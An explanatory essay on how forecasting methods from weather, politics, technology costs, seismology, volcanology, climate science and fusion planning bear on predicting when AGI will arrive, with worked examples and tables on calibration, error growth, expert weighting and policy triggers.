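Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 80% on four days, including the three wet ones, and 10% on the other six. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) call the two parts of the score calibration and refinement in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often it rained when the forecaster gave that probability. The refinement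 part is lower when a forecaster separates the wet days from the dry ones.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 80% on four days, 10% on six | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.082 |

A weather forecaster who every day gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. An AI forecaster could likewise be well calibrated by quoting how often benchmark records are broken, without knowing anything about the next model.

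Weather forecasters do well on both parts. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared rain forecasts made in Chicago with the weather that followed. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the match was close at most other probabilities too. These forecasters had nearly ideal conditions for learning, because they predicted the same kind of event every day and found out within a day or two whether it had happened.

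They also had computer models, which start from measurements of the atmosphere and calculate how it will change. The measurements are never exact, so since the early 1990s the large weather centers have run their models many times from slightly different starting points, in sets of runs called ensembles. If it rains on Saturday in 15 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 30%, which forecasters can adjust for the model's past errors. When the runs diverge quickly, forecasters know that week's weather is hard to predict.

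The range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Progress is slow because small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, halving the errors in the starting measurements extends the forecast by only two days. Meteorologists generally think day-to-day weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead.

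AI forecasters can copy the ensemble method, and the AI Futures Project does something similar when it runs its model with many different inputs. Errors compound in AI forecasts too, because a small mistake about a doubling time becomes a large one after several doublings. But the runs of a weather model share well-tested physics, and forecasters soon learn from daily scores whether the runs are spread too narrowly. AI modelers choose many of their inputs by judgment and have had very few chances to check the spread. A check in November 2026 showed that the runs had been spread too narrowly or around the wrong value.

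### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent almost 20 years testing whether experts could predict world politics, which has no equations like those that describe the atmosphere. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and that the experts rated how likely each was from 0 to 10.

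In the study, experts forecasting in their own specialty struggled to beat experts from other fields, or a simple rule based only on how often such events had happened before. Tetlock and colleagues say the study did not show that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, though people often summarize it that way. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject. Most questions covered one to five years.

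The tournament that identified the superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015 and was meant to find ways to improve forecasting. Research teams answered hundreds of questions about world events, most of which had an outcome within a year. The winning team, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. It randomly assigned some to a short course in probability, which taught them, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened. The course improved their Brier scores by about 10%. Volunteers placed in teams, where they could share information and criticize one another's reasoning, were about 23% more accurate than those who worked alone.

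The project also put the superforecasters into teams of their own. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance. Choosing good forecasters therefore made the useful range five times as long, but still less than a year.

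Another gain came from combining forecasts. Averaging removes some of the random error, but the result is often too cautious. If several people each give an event a 70% chance for different reasons, their reasons together may justify more than 70%. The project therefore pushed the average, *p*, away from 50% with a formula of this kind:

adjusted probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment makes sense only if the forecasters know different things. Many AI forecasters rely on the same few charts, so a date that ten of them agree on may be little more reliable than a date from one of them.

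Rounding forecasts to a few broad categories, as intelligence analysts do when they write "likely" or "unlikely", makes them less accurate. An executive who calls AGI by 2030 "plausible" therefore leaves out information if they have a more precise estimate in mind.

AI systems have nearly caught up with people on questions like these. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. Chance could easily explain the remaining gap. Hindustan Times points out that developers can test a bot in a way they could not test a person. They clear its memory, give it only the data available at some past date, and see how a change in its instructions would have affected its forecasts. This gives them quick feedback on thousands of old political questions,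 but none on when AGI will arrive.

Like tournament questions, questions about next year's AI models usually have clear definitions and near deadlines, so the same methods should help with them. However, superforecasters with good records in politics badly underestimated AI after 2022. Questions about AGI usually have neither a clear definition nor a near deadline. If political forecasts are useful only about a year ahead, that is a reason to be wary of using a tournament record to support an AGI date in the 2040s.

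### Political forecasts 25 years ahead

Few people have scored forecasts that reach decades ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, old ones are hard to check because many were too vague and sometimes nobody still measures the quantity they predicted. AI forecasts have this measurement problem after only a few years, because researchers revise benchmarks or stop using them.

Tetlock had a few long-range forecasts he could score. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last ones came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. The last column shows the approximate score for giving every question the same probability, equal to how often such changes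 actually happened.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Changed borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups did better than the constant probability, even though nobody could have known that probability in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than non-specialists. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and errors on border questions grew two and a half times as fast with each extra year as errors on nuclear questions.

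So some people could forecast 25 years ahead on at least one subject. The evidence is thin, though, because it includes only 15 proliferation specialists, and only three of the countries they judged became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. A specialist in 1997 could see which countries had weapons programs and expect most of the others to stay as they were. Someone forecasting AGI has to predict when an unprecedented change will happen, in a field where little stays the same for even two years.

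The two kinds of question do share some arithmetic. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

If the chance of an event stays the same in each five-year period until it happens, a 20% chance within five years becomes 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Tetlock's forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little for the longer periods.

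The yearly chance of AGI need not be constant, but the formula gives the average yearly chance that a forecast implies. A 20% chance of AGI within five years and a 40% chance within 25 imply a yearly chance that averages about 4.4% over the first five years and 1.4% over the next 20. That could be reasonable for someone who expects spending on computing power to stop growing around 2030, but it would be odd for someone who expects research to keep speeding up.

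The 1997 group also judged the risk of nuclear war, where the proliferation specialists' good scores are less impressive. They gave war a 5% chance within ten years, against 13% from the others. They scored better because there was no war, and would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007. A forecaster who has said "not yet" about AGI every year has an excellent record for the same reason, and will keep it until AGI arrives.

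### How errors in technology costs grow

Technology costs are a closer comparison, because they often improve at a steady percentage rate, as many measures of AI do. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong such trends are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + *μ* + random shock

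The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and *K* is the typical size of a shock. The shocks are permanent, so the errors accumulate. After a bad year, the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to its old trend line.

A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead should expect a typical error in the log cost of

*K* × √[(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)]

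The *τ* term inside the last bracket comes from future shocks, which no amount of data can remove. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the drift. It grows with the square of the forecast horizon but shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, *μ* was −0.10 and *K* was 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1), or about $0.30. This table gives the factor by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low:

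| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 8.34 | 2.41 |

With 33 years of data, the typical range for 2023 runs from $0.17 to $0.53. With five years, it runs from $0.09 to $0.96, and the upper end is above the 2013 price. An error of a factor of 1.75 equals between five and six years of average progress, so even with the long record, a price expected in ten years could easily come five years early or late.

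Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For various past dates, they used data from the few years before to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared more than 6,000 forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Allowing for this raises the ten-year factor for solar panels from 1.75 to about 2.1.

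They found that forecasts improved with more years of data, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable. For AI, older data has recently made forecasts worse, because METR's trend from 2019 onward underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest did so least steadily. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year with shocks of 0.24, while the price of milk fell by about 2% a year with shocks of 0.02. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress should make forecasters less sure of their dates.

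### Time or effort

A trend over time doesn't explain why costs fall. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that costs fall with experience, by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws for predicting costs on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed a plain trend over time, and that when one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

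This is to be expected while production grows at a steady rate, because time and experience then rise together. They stop rising together only when the growth rate changes. Similarly, a forecaster who extends AI benchmark scores over time and one who ties them to computing power will give similar dates as long as companies keep increasing that power at the usual rate. If spending slows around 2030, the first will still expect rapid progress and the second won't, and today's data can't show which of them is right.

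### Energy experts and the price of solar power

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Jing Meng and colleagues compared forecasts from structured surveys of experts with forecasts from four models, which projected cost trends based on time or on the amount installed. Both sets of forecasts were for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two devices for making hydrogen.

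The models' middle forecasts were closer to the real cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*. The models' ranges also contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be too narrow. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report that earlier reviews also found that experts were often seriously overconfident about technology.

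But the models were also too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, their middle forecasts were higher than actual costs in 2019. Meng and colleagues think new climate policies and changing markets sped up progress in a way that experts had not anticipated and older data did not reflect. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that this evidence is limited, because the comparison covers few technologies and at most ten years, and the same policies affected several of the technologies at once.

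Solar power has surprised forecasters for much longer. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* says that most energy models have underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated what it would cost. Pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reports that in 2015 an annual set of official US projections put the cost of building a large solar plant in 2050 at $1,500 per kilowatt. By 2024 the projection for 2050 was $700, and actual costs had already fallen below $1,500.

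Solar installations show a similar pattern. In its 2025 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world to add an average of 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, pv magazine reports. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). The forecast average could still prove right if installations are lower in later years.

Experts sometimes overestimate new technology, so their past underestimates don't prove that AGI is closer than they think. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for growth in renewable power by 2030 from 5,500 gigawatts to 4,600, mostly because of policy changes in the United States and elsewhere (RTÉ, *IEA trims renewables outlook*, 2025).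 A sudden change in policy could also slow AI, and extrapolating from past trends would not predict it.

### Benchmark scores as costs

Forecasts of electricity costs can be scored because a kilowatt-hour today is the same as a kilowatt-hour in 1980. Other products often change. The television sets in Farmer and Lafond's data improved so much that an old price and a modern one hardly refer to the same product. AGI forecasts are harder still to score because AGI has no agreed unit.

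Next year's benchmark results are much more like technology costs. Forecasters could publish a range for the Epoch Capabilities Index a year ahead, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar panel costs, and after several years they would know whether their ranges were too narrow.

Their formula also gives a rough guide to how far ahead such forecasts should go. The index's current trend is about two years old. Misjudging that trend would account for about a third of the expected squared error in a forecast for late 2027, and three-quarters in one for late 2032. Unpredictable shocks would account for the rest. These estimates assume that the underlying rate stays the same, but it changed in 2024.

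## Fields that judge rare or unprecedented events: earthquakes, volcanoes, climate and fusion

People who forecast earthquakes, eruptions, climate change and fusion power have had to do so with little or no practice on the event itself, as AGI forecasters do. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but a seismologist may wait a whole career for one large earthquake on a particular fault, and no engineer has seen a working fusion power plant.

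### The Parkfield prediction

Parkfield is a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. The last two began at the same point, and a smaller shock came 17 minutes before each.

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, predicted that the next Parkfield earthquake would come around January 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come within 5.2 years of that date. A national council that evaluates earthquake predictions endorsed the forecast, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), and scientists installed many instruments in the area.

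The earthquake came on September 28, 2004. It matched the predicted size and location but was more than 11 years late. CISN, California's seismic network, notes that this time no smaller shock came first.

The window was narrow because Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake and fitted a straight line to the other dates. The 1934 earthquake had come about a decade early, and they suspected that a foreshock had set it off. Their model allowed for early earthquakes but not late ones. The actual gaps between earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. A standard calculation that uses all five gaps and accounts for the small sample gives a 95% range that extends to about 2010, so it includes the 2004 earthquake.

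In October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 shock at Parkfield, officials warned the public of a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. None came, as should happen after 63% of such warnings. Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*, describe this false alarm and conclude that the 95% estimate had been over-simplified.

AI forecasters face a similar choice about which data to leave out. Someone who fits a trend only to models released since 2024 gets a much earlier date than someone who starts in 2019. The forecaster may have a good reason for the choice, as Bakun and Lindh thought they did, but a range calculated from the chosen data doesn't account for the chance that the reason is wrong.

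### Probabilities over decades

Seismologists now distinguish predictions from forecasts. According to LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, a prediction gives a magnitude, a region and a window of hours, days or weeks, while a forecast identifies an area where an earthquake is more likely.

The latest USGS forecast for the San Francisco Bay Area gives a 74% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the next 30 years, or about 4.4% a year if the risk is constant. In *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the seismologist Lucy Jones told ABC News that the earthquake could come in the next minute or in a hundred years. Engineers can still use the forecast to decide how strong a bridge should be.

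The previous figure, from 2014, was 72%. According to Quarnstrom (2026), in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake*, the probability has risen because no such earthquake has struck since. Stress builds up on a quiet fault, so an earthquake becomes more likely the longer the fault stays quiet. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, each year without AGI makes its arrival in the next year less likely. If steady work on current methods is bringing AGI closer, its probability should rise over time, as it does for an earthquake on a quiet fault. Laplace's rule fits better if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had.

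Official probabilities also change when scientists revise their models. A newer model of California's faults allows for earthquakes that spread from one fault to another. USGS reports that it raised the estimated 30-year chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the state from 4.7% to 7%, but lowered the estimated frequency of earthquakes around magnitude 6.7.

Until September 2025, a Japanese government panel put the chance of a huge earthquake within 30 years along the Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast, at about 80%. It now gives 60% to more than 90% using one model and 20% to 50% using another, according to *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*. The Nation (Thailand) reports in *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) that officials stressed the danger had not increased. Publishing both ranges shows how much the estimate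 depends on the model. AI Impacts, by contrast, combines the answers to its two question formats into a single headline date.

Seismologists can also partly test a model of large earthquakes against thousands of small ones, because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude. AI forecasters can test their predictions on small milestones too, but no known law connects those milestones to AGI.

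### Cooke's method for weighting experts

In 1976 a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe seemed about to erupt. The authorities evacuated much of the population for several months, but the big eruption never came, and volcanologists quarreled in public. In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Aspinall (2006) explains that this experience led to a proposal for a formal way to combine experts' opinions in a crisis. When the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active in 1995, after 400 quiet years, scientists there used the procedure in a volcanic emergency for the first time.

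Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the method, known as the Classical Model. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers to the seed questions should fall into these ranges, from lowest to highest.

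The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With *N* questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

where each *s* is the share of true answers that fell into a bin and each *p* is the share that should have. A separate information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight.

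In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions, and the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 75% |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |

B gives the narrowest ranges, but half the true answers fall outside them. C is well calibrated but gives wide ranges. Suppose A then puts the chance of a major explosion this month at 10%, B at 60% and C at 20%. The plain average is 30%, while the weighted average is 12.5%.

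The scientists on Montserrat used the method for many years. Aspinall's slides, published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, report that the scientists calibrated 75 experts and deliberately limited the differences between their weights. Tadini (2022), in *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, calls Montserrat the classic example of success in a volcanic crisis. But nobody can repeat the eruption and weight the experts equally to see whether the advice would have been worse, so the best evidence for the method comes from the seed questions.

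Researchers can set experts' weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and test them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used a larger set and found that it did better in 42 of 49. The performance-weighted forecasts were more informative but slightly less well calibrated. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level.

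Much of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges. When analysts averaged only the experts' middle estimates, their errors were typically 1.65 times as large as with the weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as with an equal-weight combination of the full ranges. A group that can't find good seed questions can therefore still get most of the benefit by weighting the experts' ranges equally.

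The main criticism is that weights based on seed questions may not show who is best at answering the main question. In an early test by the decision researcher Robert Clemen, performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later tests by others gave mixed results. Cooke argues that those tests were biased against his method. His own tests are larger, but they also use seed questions, because the true answers to the main questions rarely become known.

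This problem is worse for AGI, because nobody knows which seed questions resemble it. Benchmark forecasts are the obvious candidates. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked such forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most and were still underestimating it in the second year. An analyst could use these results to weight forecasts of next year's benchmarks. But in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear link to their long-range views, so there is little reason to expect the same weights to improve a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

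### How climate scientists narrowed a 40-year-old range

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a US panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gave the same range, after having raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007. Computers and climate models had improved greatly since 1979, but the models still disagreed, especially about clouds.

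In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues narrowed the likely range to 2.6 to 3.9 degrees by combining three kinds of evidence. Their calculation starts from a simple relationship:

sensitivity = *F* / *λ*

*F* is the extra energy the Earth traps when carbon dioxide doubles, about 4 watts per square meter. *λ* is how much more energy the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. Based on observations and models of clouds, water vapor and ice, *λ* is about 1.3, give or take 0.44. Dividing 4 by 1.3 gives 3.1 degrees, and the ends of the range give 2.3 and 4.7. The upper end is further from 3.1 because *λ* is the number being divided by.

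The warming since the 19th century provides separate evidence, though air pollution particles hid some of the effect of greenhouse gases. Past climates are another source of evidence. The last ice age was about 5 degrees colder, and scientists can estimate how much less energy the Earth absorbed then.

For each possible sensitivity, the researchers worked out how well it fitted each kind of evidence, then multiplied the results. This simplified example uses invented numbers, where 1 is the best fit:

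| Sensitivity | Clouds and other processes | Recent warming | Past climates | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 3 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 5 degrees | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 5% |

The last column assumes that the three values were equally likely at the start. All three columns of evidence count against 2 degrees, and although none rules it out alone, together they lower its probability to 19%. In the real study, the ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 degrees.

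Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent. When Sherwood and his colleagues tested different starting assumptions and allowed for some dependence between the kinds of evidence, the likely range widened only to 2.3–4.5 degrees. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a range of 2.5–4 degrees.

The AI Futures Project also combines three methods, but all three depend on models from the same few companies over the same few years. Suppose each method gives a date with a typical error of three years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 1.7 years. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the average has a typical error of 2.8 years, so adding the second and third methods reduces the error by only 0.2 years.

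Climate scientists also had an easier quantity to estimate because climate sensitivity, unlike the pace of AI progress, changes little over the decades they spend measuring it. Old evidence therefore remains useful.

### Fusion and forecasts with conditions

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion, the process that powers the sun, within two decades. Researchers have often made similar predictions since, and there is still no fusion power plant.

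A 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration was more careful. It gave a different date for a demonstration plant at each of five levels of effort:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Level funding | Never |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |

Funding rose for a few years and then fell below the lowest of these paths. The 1990 date depended on an effort the government never made, so the lack of a plant is not evidence against that date.

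It is not evidence for the date either. ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, suggests that generous funding might not have been enough. Its members have committed more than 20 billion euros. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected operations to begin around 2016, but the 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional, because the project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. An overall probability also requires the chance of a slowdown and the chance of AGI if a slowdown happens. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. If it is 70% likely, the overall chance is 22%.

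Stating the conditions lets people who disagree about politics use the same technical forecast. It also gives forecasters an excuse, because a forecast can't be proved wrong if its conditions are never met. The 1976 plan limited this problem by covering both low and high funding. An AI forecast could do the same by giving dates for several levels of spending on computing power, and for pauses of one or five years.

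Another reason Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions is that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. A pair of forecasts, one with a policy and one without it, at least gives them an estimate of the policy's effect.

### Planning without an agreed date

Some decisions have to be made before forecasters agree. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a set of methods for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. Planners test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them.

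London's flood planners did this for the Thames estuary. They worked out how much sea-level rise each set of defenses could handle and how long each set would take to build. They monitor the sea level and other indicators, and can decide sooner if the water rises faster than expected.

An example with invented costs shows how this could work for AGI:

| Policy | Cost if AGI comes early | Cost if AGI comes late |
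|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 30 | 40 |
| Wait for proof | 100 | 0 |
| Build expertise now, do more if warning signs appear | 45 | 10 |

Building expertise has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of early AGI between about 15% and 67%. Two people could therefore disagree greatly about the date and still choose the same policy, provided they roughly agree on the losses. If the loss from building expertise when AGI comes late is 25 instead of 10, the range shrinks to between 31% and 50%.

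In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend preparing for several AI futures, starting with investments that are useful in all of them, such as government experts who can test AI systems. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous ability first exists, even if no product offers it yet. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments need to set up the programs beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that acting too early can do harm, since badly designed rules can favor large companies and discourage useful research.

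Other groups are planning similarly. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for testing policies, from a new slump in AI to an explosive rise in its abilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes. In January 2026, two members of Congress met with outside experts to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

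### Triggers that depend on imperfect measures

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans. They suggest two triggers: AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The obvious objection is that these triggers rely on the same measures that make AGI hard to forecast. Suppose "several weeks" means 80 hours of human work. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the date still depends on which measure officials use:

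| Measure | Horizon in fall 2026 | Reaches 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | May 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | About 7 hours | December 2027 |
| Research tasks at OpenAI, 50% success | 2.2 hours | Spring 2028 |

The research trigger is even less clear. AI could be said to have met it at Anthropic some time ago if the measure is lines of code, but not if the measure is major contributions that AI makes on its own.

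Sarma and colleagues recognize much of this problem in their review. They warn against using indicators to trigger automatic responses, because AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other striking thresholds without much change in policy. They would use the indicators to guide regular reassessment. That avoids a drastic response to a faulty test, but it also lets reluctant officials keep reassessing instead of acting.

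Japan's earthquake alerts are a useful compromise. The government can issue one of two alerts after unusual activity near the Nankai Trough. Sing Tao Headline's *日本地震｜日政府上调南海海槽地震机率* (2026) reports that the lower alert now means about a 1% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week, ten times the usual risk, and the higher one means about 10%. The government issued the lower alert for the first time in August 2024 and lifted it after a week without a major earthquake. A false alarm causes relatively little disruption because the government mainly asks people to check evacuation routes and store supplies.

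AI policy could use graded responses in the same way. An uncertain reading might lead to outside testing within weeks, while a pause in training would require consistent readings from several measures. If the response to a single reading is modest, an error would do little harm. However, Japan can estimate its percentages from past earthquakes, and no such record exists for AGI.

### What AI forecasters have adopted

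AI forecasters have adopted some of these practices. LEAP and the AI Futures Project publish probabilities as well as dates, and state the conditions they assume. Frontier companies have safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model gains certain abilities. These thresholds work like triggers, though the companies usually decide for themselves whether a model has reached them.

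Weighting experts by their past calibration is much less common. LEAP's headline dates are medians that count every expert equally, although the panel now has enough scored benchmark questions to try weighting experts by Cooke's method on short-range forecasts. Rival teams also rarely test one another's models, though Sarma and colleagues recommend it.

AI forecasting has no council like the one that reviewed the Parkfield earthquake prediction before officials acted on it. Such a council could ask why a forecaster had left out certain data, or how wide the range would be without a favored assumption. It would have to question forecasters rigorously, since the Parkfield council endorsed a 95% window that turned out to be wrong.
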